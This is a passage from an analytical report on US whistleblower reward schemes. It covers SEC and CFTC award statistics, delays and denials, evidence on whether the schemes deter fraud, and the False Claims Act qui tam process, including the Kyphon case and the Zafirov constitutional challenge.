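### Denials

Success rates are better measured per claim than per tip, because people claim an award only after the SEC has won a case. Most claimants still get nothing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* puts the share of successful claims at 15.6 percent, down from 34.5 percent in 2024.

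The share of claims approved depends heavily on which claims the SEC happens to process, so the drop may not mean that the SEC has turned sharply against whistleblowers. Claimants can apply for an award in any case the SEC posts on its website, even if their tip had nothing to do with it. When staff clear out a batch of hopeless claims, the approval rate falls without harming any deserving claimant. In the same year, the SEC used its short procedure for weak claims 198 times. Among the claims that received a full preliminary determination, staff recommended 82 awards and 114 denials, so 42 percent of the recommendations were favourable.

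According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025, the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. It had granted no awards in a fiscal year's first quarter only once before since 2016. A government shutdown closed much of the agency for about half of the quarter, which may explain why it decided so few claims, but not why it rejected all of them.

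Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a partner at Phillips & Cohen, was more hopeful. In the firm's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), he saw reason for "cautious optimism". The 82 recommended awards support this view, because a recommendation in one year often becomes an award in the next. By the end of September 2026 the SEC had made 65 awards, so his view proved more accurate than the alarm over the first quarter. Both McKessy and the SEC's critics earn their living from whistleblower cases or campaign for whistleblowers, so it helps to check their claims against the counts.

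### Delay

The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, is campaigning against what it calls "crippling delays" in the SEC scheme. In its *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026), the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, reports that successful claimants in its own scheme have waited an average of more than two and a half years from the deadline for claims to the final order. This wait begins after the investigation and the court case have ended.

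At the 10 percent discount rate used earlier, a $1 million award paid after a wait of two and a half years is worth about $790,000 on the day the claim period closes, and less on the day the employee decides whether to report.

The CFTC blames part of the delay on how it sets award percentages. Staff had to weigh every factor for a small award as carefully as for a large one. To judge how much a whistleblower had helped, they might read hundreds of pages of investigative records, and colleagues could still disagree over a few percentage points. Claimants offered less than 30 percent had a reason to object, and objections took more staff time.

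The CFTC worries, plausibly, that long waits will discourage people from reporting. Its figures show no obvious sign of this, with tips rising from 58 in fiscal 2012 to 760 in 2018 and 1,744 in 2024. But people may not learn about the delay until after they have reported, or tips might have grown even faster without it. Delay may also mainly discourage well-paid insiders who take legal advice first, which would lower the quality of tips before it reduced their number.

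### Who gets the money

The CFTC's awards are also unevenly spread. Between 2014 and the end of 2025, it granted 73 awards worth more than $395 million in total.

| Size of award | Number of awards | Share of awards | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million or less | 52 | 71% | 4% |
| Over $2 million, up to $5 million | 8 | 11% | 6% |
| Over $5 million, up to $10 million | 6 | 8% | 12% |
| Over $10 million, up to $15 million | 3 | 4% | 10% |
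| Over $15 million, up to $25 million | 2 | 3% | 11% |
| Over $25 million | 2 | 3% | 56% |

The average award is $5.4 million, but two people received more than half of all the money. The 52 people in the lowest group shared about $16 million, or roughly $300,000 each. Even a guaranteed award of $300,000 would not cover the $600,000 expected loss that the employee in the earlier example faced.

News coverage concentrates on the largest awards. This may help the schemes, because people who overestimate the likely payment are more willing to report, but it also means that many successful whistleblowers will receive far less than they expected.

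The uneven spread of awards also affects lawyers, who, as the CFTC points out, often work for a share of the award and collect nothing if the claim fails. A third of a $300,000 award is $100,000, for work that may take several years and carries a high risk of earning nothing. Experienced lawyers therefore have good reason to turn down such cases and wait for bigger ones, which leaves some honest employees without help. Employees who cannot find a lawyer also cannot report to the SEC anonymously.

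*The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), by Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, examines the lawyers who do take these cases, using records obtained from the regulators under freedom of information law. Platt found that whistleblowers with lawyers had collected most of the award money, and that a disproportionate share had gone to clients of a small group of repeat-player firms, some of which employ former SEC officials. Platt worries that an agency swamped with tips may come to rely on familiar lawyers to screen them. Private firms would then have a large say in which frauds the government looks at, with little public scrutiny of how they choose.

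Successful firms may simply pick the best cases. By rejecting most callers, a firm can have a high success rate even if SEC staff treat every tip alike. Good lawyers may also improve a tip by organising the documents and explaining which laws the conduct broke, which should help an agency with too many tips. Former officials are likely to be especially good at this because they know what investigators need.

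Platt's findings are compatible with both accounts. To distinguish between them, a researcher would have to compare equally strong tips from well-connected and unknown lawyers, but the files that show how strong each tip was are confidential. Either way, whistleblowers with experienced lawyers have better odds, though such lawyers may not take a modest case.

### The CFTC's sudden increase

The CFTC's annual totals vary even more than the SEC's. Schmitt (2026), in *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*, reports that the agency approved only two awards in fiscal 2025, totalling $4.6 million. It had made awards to 15 people the year before.

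In June 2026 the CFTC awarded more than $8 million to five people who had helped it recover funds for defrauded investors (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Awards Five Whistleblowers $8 Million for Enforcement Tips*, 2026). Between July and September it awarded more than $150 million to another ten, according to Newsroom America. Fuson's *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (2026) appears to combine the two announcements. The combined total is almost exactly what the SEC awarded in the same fiscal year, although the SEC receives many times as many tips.

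The awards from that summer came to more than a third of everything the CFTC had granted in the previous 12 years, and about 70 percent of the $213 million its award fund held in September 2025. The agency can use money from further sanctions to pay awards if the fund runs short.

Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026) reports that the CFTC made another group award in November, the second month of its new fiscal year. The 14 recipients shared more than $11 million, an average of about $800,000 each.

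The jump from $4.6 million to more than $150 million more likely came from a few large cases reaching the end of the queue together than from anything in the rules. The CFTC announced its new presumption in favour of 30 percent awards on 11 September 2026 (Smoak, 2026, *CFTC Adopts 30% Presumption for Whistleblower Awards Under $5M*). By then the summer's decisions were nearly complete. The presumption also has a $5 million limit, so it could hardly account for ten awards that averaged $15 million.

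The CFTC does not expect the presumption to cost much. It reviewed 43 past matters with awards of up to $5 million and found that about 30 percent would have led to larger awards under the new rule. The extra cost would have been less than $4 million over the life of the scheme, or 1 percent of all the money awarded.

The CFTC's main purpose is to pay whistleblowers faster. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Seeks Faster Tipster Payouts for Awards Below $5 Million* (2026) explains that the agency wants its lawyers to spend less time on small awards, which make up about 82 percent of the total, so they can spend more on larger claims. For the small awards, staff will only need to check that the whistleblower gave more than limited help and did nothing to forfeit the presumption.

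The SEC's experience suggests that the rule makes awards more generous. After the SEC introduced its own presumption, 89 percent of cases with awards of up to $5 million received the maximum percentage, up from 46 percent. The SEC also reported that the change had sped up its decisions, but it did not say by how much, and continuing complaints about delay suggest that the time saved was modest.

The CFTC considered setting the limit at $15 million, which would have covered 94 percent of past awards. It chose $5 million partly to match the SEC, since many firms deal with both regulators and a lawyer might steer clients towards the more attractive scheme. It also considered hiring more staff to clear the queue, but preferred to make existing staff more efficient. Hiring more staff might have been better for people who had already waited two years.

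CFTC claimants have one further advantage over those at the SEC, because they can challenge the size of an award in court.

By the end of 2025, tips that earned CFTC awards had contributed to cases with more than $3.3 billion in financial remedies, including about $160 million for victims. Whistleblowers were involved in about 42 percent of the agency's enforcement actions in fiscal 2024. These figures show that the CFTC uses the tips, but not how many of the cases it would have brought without them, or how many whistleblowers would have come forward without the prospect of an award.

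### Fewer cases, smaller awards

Awards are a share of what a regulator collects, so they eventually rise and fall with the number of cases it brings, and the SEC is bringing fewer. In the year to September 2026, it filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports a 22 percent fall in actions in one year.

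In fiscal 2024 the SEC filed 583 actions and obtained orders for $8.2 billion. More than half of that total came from a judgment against Terraform Labs, a bankrupt cryptocurrency company that had little prospect of paying in full. Even without Terraform, the amount ordered was more than three times the 2026 figure.

The 2026 figures also overstate what is available for awards. In 113 of the 348 actions, the SEC sought to bar or suspend people from the industry after an earlier conviction or court order, not to recover money. A court in a separate case treated $235 million of the $1.095 billion as already satisfied, which leaves $860 million for the SEC itself to collect.

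At award rates of 10 to 30 percent, $860 million would support awards of $86 million to $258 million if the SEC collected every dollar and every case involved an eligible whistleblower. If whistleblower cases accounted for only two-fifths of the money, close to their share of the CFTC's actions in 2024, the range would be $34 million to $103 million. Even the top of that range is well below the $158 million that the SEC awarded in fiscal 2026. Awards based on what other authorities collect in related actions could raise these totals.

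The SEC may also find the money harder to collect. Two-thirds of its standalone actions in 2026 included charges against at least one individual. Individuals usually have less money than companies, and some have already spent or hidden what they took. Charging them may well be the better way to deter fraud, but it does little to increase the whistleblower's award.

None of this will show up in the award totals for some time, because awards over the next few years will come largely from cases the SEC has already won. Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the SEC, in its accounts, estimates probable future awards at between $218 million and $654 million. These are 10 and 30 percent of about $2.2 billion, so the range seems to reflect uncertainty about what percentage the SEC will award. A backlog of that size could keep payments steady for a few years after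 the number of new cases has fallen.

The SEC's leaders reject the idea that fewer cases mean weaker enforcement. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, calls enforcement actions and financial remedies "important measures of activity" but not the most telling ones. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) says the leadership sees the past year as a starting point, not the new normal, and is encouraging staff to open cases that fit its priorities. An agency that drops trivial cases to concentrate on serious fraud could protect investors better while bringing fewer cases. The SEC returned about $731 million to harmed investors in 2026, which matters more to them than the number of actions.

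The number of cases and the size of the sanctions do matter, though, to an employee deciding whether to report. If the chance of a successful case fell by 22 percent along with the number of actions, the 5 percent in the earlier example would become 3.9 percent, and the sanctions needed to break even would rise from $60 million to about $77 million. The chance may fall much further for an employee who reports a lower-priority violation, and may not fall at all for one whose evidence fits the agency's current priorities.

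### Has the scheme reduced fraud?

The number of cases cannot show whether a reward scheme deters fraud. The drop in 2026 followed a change of leadership and a deliberate change of priorities, so it is unlikely to mean there was less fraud to find. To measure deterrence, researchers need to know how much fraud there is, and most of it is never discovered.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. It uses the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced the firm's clients to find new auditors and brought them extra scrutiny. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the additional frauds found among them indicate how many normally stay hidden. The paper concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times and that around 10 percent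 of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year.

Even a sizeable deterrent effect is hard to detect with so few known cases. Among 1,000 large companies, about 100 commit fraud in a year, and about 33 of those frauds eventually come to light. If a reward scheme prevented a fifth of all fraud, the number coming to light would fall from 33 to about 26. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, so a study that finds no effect may have had too few cases to detect one.

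Better detection makes deterrence harder to measure, because researchers can count only the frauds that come to light. If known fraud fell by 20 percent while the scheme raised the share of frauds that surface by a quarter, actual fraud must have fallen by 36 percent. A fall in known fraud is therefore likely to understate deterrence, unless the authorities have become worse at finding fraud for some other reason.

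Comparing fraud before and after 2010 would not show the scheme's effect either, because the Dodd-Frank Act changed many other rules at the same time and the financial crisis had just made investors and auditors more suspicious. The SEC scheme covers every listed company, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that first faced the risk of a paid whistleblower under Dodd-Frank with companies that already faced some risk before 2010. The second group had shareholders that were pension funds of states with qui tam laws covering fraud against the state. False accounts at these companies could cost the state money, so those laws already created some risk, and Dodd-Frank changed less for them.

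Accounting fraud became 12 to 22 percent less likely at the newly exposed companies, relative to the comparison group. Both groups went through the financial crisis and were subject to the rest of Dodd-Frank, so these can explain the result only if they affected the two groups differently.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the two groups of companies differ in other ways. Pension funds do not choose their shares at random, and the companies they hold may always have had closer supervision from investors. The design also depends on executives at the comparison companies having understood the risk from the state laws, which were an unusual way to pursue accounting fraud. If they had not, Dodd-Frank would have been as new to them as to everyone else, and the comparison would understate its effect. The estimate is therefore evidence of deterrence, but the true size of the effect is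 uncertain.

Other researchers have looked for signs of misconduct that do not depend on someone being caught. In *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?*, Wiedman and Zhu found evidence that the scheme reduced aggressive reporting, which means choosing the accounting treatment that makes profits look as good as possible. Researchers can look for this in published accounts, which gives them many more observations than a study of proven fraud would have. However, much aggressive reporting is legal, and unusual accounts can also reflect an unusual year. Companies may have become slightly more cautious while those committing serious fraud carried on.

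Researchers can also study undetected misconduct by looking at insider trading. Executives have to disclose trades in their own company's shares, so researchers can test whether those trades are suspiciously profitable. Raleigh concludes in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* that the threat of whistleblowing discourages executives from exploiting what they know. But a profitable trade can be legal, and public disclosures do not cover an executive who tips off a friend. An executive who fears a whistleblower might switch to tipping off friends, which would make the disclosed trades look cleaner than the executive's real conduct.

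The three studies reach similar conclusions but have different weaknesses, so a single mistake is less likely to explain all of them. Together they make it more likely than not that the scheme has deterred some misconduct. They are much weaker evidence on whether larger awards would deter more. Dodd-Frank introduced awards, anonymity and stronger protection from retaliation at the same time, so Congress cannot tell from their combined effect which part to expand.

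These findings also reflect how executives reacted when the scheme was new, while the SEC was building up its whistleblower office and awards were growing. Deterrence depends on what would-be offenders expect to happen after somebody reports them. If executives see the number of cases falling and conclude that the SEC will pursue fewer tips, the deterrent effect could shrink even though the award rules stay the same.

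## The False Claims Act: rewards through private lawsuits

The False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the federal government, lets an employee who learns that a company is cheating the government sue it on the government's behalf. This is called a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for a person who sues for the king as well as for himself. The employee can continue the suit even if government lawyers decline to take part, whereas a whistleblower who tips off the SEC cannot bring the case if the SEC decides not to pursue it.

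Congress passed the Act in 1863, during the Civil War, because it was concerned that suppliers were defrauding the Union Army. After abuses by defence contractors, Congress strengthened the Act in 1986, raising damages from double to triple the government's loss and giving whistleblowers larger rewards. Health care has since become the main target of lawsuits under the Act. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, pays hospitals and doctors based on what they report, and officials can rarely check whether a patient needed a treatment.

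### From sealed complaint to payment

Kyphon sold equipment for kyphoplasty, an operation that repairs a fractured vertebra with bone cement. Surgeons can safely perform it without keeping the patient in hospital. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) reports that Medicare paid $500 to $2,000 for an outpatient procedure and $6,000 to $11,000 for a hospital stay. Kyphon allegedly urged hospitals to admit patients for short stays, which brought the hospitals more money and let Kyphon charge more for its kits.

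Two Kyphon employees sued the company in December 2005. *Health Care Fraud and Abuse*, a history of the case, describes what they had seen. Chuck Bates, a sales representative, had taught hospitals to bill for kyphoplasty as an inpatient procedure, and his territory's sales had grown from $16,000 to $200,000 a month. Craig Patrick, who worked on insurance payments, knew that Kyphon had promised a Nashville hospital free kits if it started admitting some patients.

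A relator first needs a lawyer, because the courts do not let relators represent themselves. The lawyer files the complaint under seal, so the government can see it but the company and the public cannot. A judge can dismiss the case if the relator talks about it. The Justice Department has 60 days to investigate and can ask for extensions, typically of six months each. Most cases stay sealed for about two years, and the relator may spend that time working for the company they are suing.

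The Justice Department then decides whether to intervene, which means joining the case with its own lawyers. It does so in about a quarter of cases. If it declines, the relator can go on alone. Either way, the court unseals the complaint and the company must respond. Few cases reach trial, because companies tend to settle the strong ones and relators often drop the weak ones. Kyphon settled for $75 million in May 2008 without admitting guilt. By 2015, 140 hospitals had also settled over unnecessary kyphoplasty stays, which brought the total to $214 million.

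A company that loses in court owes three times what its false claims cost the government, plus a penalty for each claim. The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joined the case and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. A contractor that overcharged by $4 million would owe $12 million before penalties. The relator's share of that would be $1.8 million to $3 million if the government joined, and $3 million to $3.6 million if it did not.

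The higher share compensates relators and their lawyers for doing all the work, but most relators would still prefer the government's help. In this invented example, the claim is worth $1.9 million on average with the government's help, a 20 percent share and an 80 percent chance of winning, compared with $1.1 million without that help, at a 30 percent share and a 30 percent chance.

Under the first-to-file rule, only the first person to sue over a particular fraud can bring the case, whereas the SEC divides an award among everyone who qualifies. An employee who waits for a colleague to act may therefore get no reward. This gives employees a strong reason to file quickly, but also tempts them to file before the evidence is ready. Relators also cannot sue over a matter that the government is already pursuing, or over information that is already public unless they were its original source.

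### What a relator gains and gives up

Relators have a better chance of a reward because they can continue a case alone if the government declines to join. Suppose the government joins a quarter of cases and wins 90 percent of them, while relators win 10 percent of the cases it declines. A relator's overall chance is then 22.5 percent plus 7.5 percent, or 30 percent, and a quarter of that chance comes from cases that government lawyers thought too weak to join. An SEC whistleblower, who cannot continue alone, would have only the 22.5 percent chance.

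In exchange, relators give up their anonymity. An SEC whistleblower can permanently keep their name from the public by reporting through a lawyer, but a relator's name normally becomes public when the court unseals the complaint. Dey and colleagues identified about 1,600 employee relators from court files. For someone in a small industry, losing anonymity may matter more than a better chance of winning, since in the earlier example anonymity lowered the break-even sanction more than a larger award share did.

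Somebody also has to pay for the lawsuit. Casey and Niblett argue that this cost is an advantage because it deters people with weak information. Suppose winning brings a relator $1 million and losing costs $100,000. An employee with a 50 percent chance of winning would gain $450,000 on average by suing, while one with a 5 percent chance would lose $45,000 on average and so would not sue. If suing were free, both would file. Casey and Niblett conclude that raising whistleblowers' costs, or lowering their rewards, can sometimes improve enforcement.

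In practice lawyers carry much of this risk, so they do a lot of the screening, which helps explain why relators succeed far more often than SEC tipsters. Leder-Luis examined 3,269 health-care suits from 1987 onwards and found that 36 percent recovered money, while the SEC made roughly one award for every 560 tips in 2025. The two rates have different starting points, because a relator has already found a lawyer willing to go to court, while anybody can fill in the SEC's form.

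A 36 percent chance and a 20 percent share would lower the break-even recovery from $60 million to about $8.4 million for the employee in the running example, who faces an expected loss of $600,000. But the median health-care settlement in Leder-Luis's data was only $1.5 million, and the median payment to the whistleblower was $250,000. A typical suit would therefore not be worthwhile for this employee, although it might well be for a hospital clerk with less to lose.

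### The latest figures

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* describes the biggest year in the Act's history.

| Year to September 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Settlements and judgments | over $6.8 billion |
| Of which from qui tam suits | over $5.3 billion |
| Of which from health care | over $5.7 billion |
| New qui tam suits | 1,297 |
| Investigations opened by the government | 401 |

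Relators filed about a third more suits than the previous year's 980, which was then a record. For comparison, the SEC obtained orders for $1.1 billion in the year to September 2026.

Some of the $6.8 billion has yet to be collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the total includes large judgments under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The coalition supports whistleblowers' lawyers, so it has no obvious reason to understate the total.

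According to Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025*, 43 percent of the qui tam money, about $2.3 billion, came from cases that the government had not joined. Most of that came from the Janssen case, which relators took to trial after the government declined. Without Janssen, the share falls to just under a fifth. The remaining cases still brought in around $700 million that an agency with sole control over its cases might never have pursued.

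Leder-Luis found that relators won about 75 health-care settlements a year from 1995 to 2012, when the data end, while filings and dismissals kept rising. If that pattern has continued, a relator who files today has a chance of success much lower than 36 percent.

### Do stronger rewards bring in better cases?

The best-known evidence that these rewards work is a comparison by Dyck and colleagues, which found that employees revealed 41 percent of health-care frauds and 14 percent of frauds in other industries. The comparison depends on very few cases. Excluding frauds that the companies disclosed themselves, employees revealed 7 of 17 in health care and 19 of 135 in other industries. If two of those seven had come to light some other way, the health-care figure would be 29 percent.

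Some of the health-care employees also weren't seeking an award. Weston Smith, a finance executive who revealed the accounting fraud at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, filed no qui tam suit. Dyck and colleagues thought he may have wanted to avoid legal liability, and he went to prison for his part in the fraud. Awards may explain other employees' decisions, since the three settled qui tam cases in the sample paid the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

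Dyck and colleagues also checked whether rewards had led to many baseless accusations in the health-care industry. They counted the shareholder lawsuits that a judge dismissed, that settled for under $3 million or that otherwise looked unfounded. These made up 13 of 30 suits in health care (43 percent) and 272 of 471 in other industries (58 percent). With only 30 health-care suits, the gap could be due to chance, but the figures do not support the fear that rewards bring many false claims.

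Dey and colleagues had far more data, with 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012, and a better way to isolate the effect of money. The United States has 12 regional appeals courts, and each one's rulings bind only the trial courts in its own region. Three rulings made suing more attractive in one region at a time:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, limited the government's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined.
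- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, let relators claim more damages than they had alleged at the start.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, upheld penalties far larger than the damages.

The researchers compared trial courts in these regions with those elsewhere, before and after each ruling. Greater willingness among local employees to report fraud does not lead judges to issue such rulings, so a difference that appears afterwards probably comes from the ruling.

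Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 percent more suits. The average court received about three a year, so the increase is roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. Investigations became 36.5 percent longer, which suggests that government lawyers found more to look into. The share of suits that the government joined rose by about 3 percentage points, as did the share that ended in settlement. Both shares should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists.

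The rise in settlements is weak evidence that the quality of cases improved, because companies may have settled out of fear of larger penalties even if the evidence against them was no better than before. The increase in cases that the government joined is stronger evidence, although the Ninth Circuit's ruling also gave government lawyers a reason to join cases they would otherwise have lost control over. To check for a general change in enforcement, Dey and colleagues looked at suits that the Justice Department had started on its own, which the rulings affected much less.

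The study also cannot show how much an extra percentage point of award would bring in, because nobody knows how much each ruling was worth to a typical relator. It gives good evidence that people respond to stronger incentives, but little guidance on what share to pay.

Dey and colleagues found that the rulings did not reduce internal reporting, and their estimate makes a fall of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. Just over half of the employee relators had told their employer first. By the relators' accounts, the company ignored the problem in 60 percent of these cases, tried to cover it up in 10 percent and opened an investigation in 6 percent. Companies that deal with complaints properly seldom end up in court, so these percentages do not describe companies in general, but they suggest that many suits begin with a complaint that nobody took seriously.

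### Motives, stress and regret

Kesselheim and colleagues' interviews with pharmaceutical relators fit this account. Few had set out to sue, and they eventually did so because of how the company responded to their internal complaints. This makes it easier to believe that money did not motivate them, at least when they first complained. The award may have mattered more later, when they had to decide whether to begin years of litigation and needed a lawyer to finance it.

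The relators who described illness, lost careers and regret in those interviews had won their cases, so those who lost may have fared even worse. Dey and colleagues found less severe effects. They traced the careers of 89 relators through a professional networking site, and the average relator started a new job after about a year. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52 percent and worse for 10 percent, while most of the rest had become self-employed or gave too little information to judge. In public records for a larger group, relators were no more likely than comparable colleagues to go bankrupt or divorce, although more of them faced court judgments over debts soon after suing.

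The findings differ partly because the studies sampled different people. People whose careers have collapsed are less likely to keep an online profile, so the sample from the networking site probably makes life after a lawsuit look better than it is. The pharmaceutical relators had sued some of the richest companies in the country, and many were managers with specialised careers. Someone who codes invoices for one hospital can do the same job at another, but a drug company executive has few other potential employers. An engineer at a leading technology company is probably in a position closer to the executive's.

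Dey and colleagues set an expected award of $140,000 against these losses. They multiplied an 18.5 percent chance of settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 percent share for the relator, before lawyers' fees. By this estimate, the Act roughly compensates relators as a group, but about four out of five get nothing, and the others wait about four years on average.

### How much fraud the suits prevent

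Leder-Luis tried to measure deterrence in dollars, using Medicare's records of what it paid for each kind of treatment. The study covers four groups of successful suits, chosen because they were large and the alleged fraud was visible in the records. For each group, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. For three groups, Leder-Luis based the estimate on other kinds of medical spending that had grown at a similar pace. Where that growth had happened in different years, Leder-Luis shifted the data in time to line up with the spending in question. For the fourth group, the estimate was based on hospitals in states where no hospital had faced such a suit. The estimated saving is the gap between predicted and actual spending over the next five years.

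| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims for unusually costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | –$42 million |
| Unnecessary hospital stays for kyphoplasty | $214 million | $281 million |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| **Total** | **$1.9 billion** | **$18.9 billion** |

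The headline result is that suits that settled for $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly ten times as much, but 92 percent of the saving comes from the first row. The other three rows together have savings of about $1.5 billion and settlements of just under $1 billion, which is still a good return but a much smaller one.

The first row concerns "outlier" payments, which Medicare makes to hospitals for patients who cost far more than usual. Hospitals could manipulate the formula by changing the costs they reported. When relators sued Tenet, a large hospital company, in November 2002, these payments had reached about $500 million a month, and they soon fell by more than half. The estimate assumes that they would otherwise have kept climbing for five years, but Medicare would probably have noticed before then. Medicare also tightened the formula in 2003, which would have reduced the payments even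 if nobody had sued. The scandal may have hastened that change, but it was not entirely due to the lawsuits.

Leder-Luis repeated the calculation assuming that spending in all four groups would have stayed flat, which lowers the saving to $5.6 billion, almost three times the settlements. This figure is more cautious, but it still includes all of the outlier savings as an effect of the lawsuits.

The Botox result shows that some of the treatment involved in an alleged fraud can be worth paying for. The manufacturer, Allergan, paid $600 million to settle allegations that it had promoted the drug for headaches and other unapproved uses. About two months later, regulators approved Botox for migraine, and spending rose. The study also looked for harm to patients after the kyphoplasty suits, which might have made doctors too cautious, and found none.

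These estimates leave out any effect on other kinds of fraud, which would make the true benefit larger. But they come from big, successful cases that account for only about 7 percent of the money relators have recovered in health care. The government's own costs were small by comparison, at most $108.5 million for health-care suits in 2018, according to Leder-Luis. That figure excludes companies' legal bills and the time of relators whose suits failed.

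The study also identifies a flaw in how the Act pays whistleblowers. The award depends on past fraud, but much of the public benefit comes from preventing future fraud. Suppose a clinic overcharges by $100,000 a month. If an employee exposes it after three months, triple damages would be $900,000 and a 20 percent award would be $180,000. After five years the award would be $3.6 million, although the early report would have saved the public far more. The first-to-file rule discourages waiting, because a colleague might sue first, but it has little effect on an employee who is the only one who knows. Leder-Luis suggests basing part of the award on later savings. That would solve the problem in principle, but relators would wait even longer to be paid, and it would lead to arguments over estimates like those in the table.

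### What carries over to other industries

The finding that employees respond to money should apply fairly widely, since it does not depend on anything specific to medicine. Deterrence may carry over as well. Chicago Booth reports that Heemin Lee's study of state versions of the Act found that exposure to them reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent, although accounting fraud is very different from false medical billing. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd survey the research on American reward schemes in general and call it "rather encouraging".

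The size of the savings is much less likely to carry over. Medicare pays by treatment code, so a single dishonest practice can produce thousands of false claims, each with a known price. Lawyers can therefore estimate the damages before accepting a case, and Leder-Luis could estimate the savings afterwards. Few other industries keep records that make misconduct so easy to measure. Of the 5,967 qui tam suits in Leder-Luis's data, 55 percent concerned health care and 11 percent defence. In 2025 health care accounted for more than four-fifths of the money recovered.

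The Act also applies only when someone makes a false claim for government money or avoids a payment owed to the government. It does not cover a company that endangers the public without cheating the government. It also does not cover a risk that has not yet caused a loss, because there are no damages to triple. It can cover broken promises to a government customer. In 2025 the Justice Department continued to pursue contractors that had knowingly violated cybersecurity requirements, and an AI developer that sells to the government could face a similar suit over its contract.

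Large rewards may also do more harm where safety depends on open discussion inside the company. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Zheng and Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward for reporting outside is too generous, the manager keeps quiet and the defect remains. This risk would be greater for engineering faults, which usually need a worker's help to fix, than for billing fraud, which seldom does. The model is theoretical, and Dey and colleagues' data on internal reporting cannot test it because the data cover what employees told managers, not what managers told employees.

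### The constitutional challenge

Since 2024 relators have also faced the risk that a court will find their suits unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, accused several medical businesses of exaggerating how ill their patients were to get more money from Medicare. The government declined to join, and Zafirov continued alone. On 30 September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case and became the first federal judge to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Battle Continues* (2026).

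The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States". Mizelle reasoned that a relator uses the government's power to enforce the law, yet nobody appoints relators and they do not answer to the president. A relator can choose whom to sue in the government's name and which arguments to make. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Landmark Constitutional Challenge* traces the challenge to a 2023 Supreme Court dissent in which Justice Clarence Thomas questioned the provisions.

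Zafirov and the government both appealed. Supporters of the Act point out that Congress has passed qui tam laws since its first session in 1789, so the people who wrote the Constitution evidently thought it allowed them. They also argue that the government stays in charge because it can take over a relator's case or ask the court to dismiss it. Opponents reply that an old practice can still be unconstitutional, and that having the right to step in does not mean the government directs the case.

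On 1 September 2026 three judges of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, unanimously overturned Mizelle's ruling. They held that a relator is not an officer because an officer holds a continuing position established by law. According to Phillips & Cohen's *Ruling Reaffirms the False Claims Act does not violate the Appointments Clause*, the court reasoned that a relator's role is temporary, brings no continuing pay and involves duties personal to that relator. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

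The judges did not settle the broader argument about presidential control. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) observes that control dominated the hearing in December 2025 but played almost no part in the decision. The case has gone back to the trial court, which must consider two other clauses. The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. How much control the government has over a relator matters a great deal under both.

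Lawyers quoted in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expect someone to ask the Supreme Court to review the Eleventh Circuit's decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* (2026) says the justices are less likely to agree, because the appeals courts do not conflict and part of the case is unfinished. A conflict could still arise, because similar challenges are pending before the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

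Qui tam suits can go ahead everywhere in the meantime, but relators are in the weakest position when the government has declined to join their suits, because it controls those cases least. If the courts eventually allowed only suits the government joins, relators would depend on the Justice Department's choices much as SEC whistleblowers depend on the SEC's. An employee who sues now may wait four years for a result, and the law could change before then.

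## Experiments on whether money increases reporting or displaces conscience

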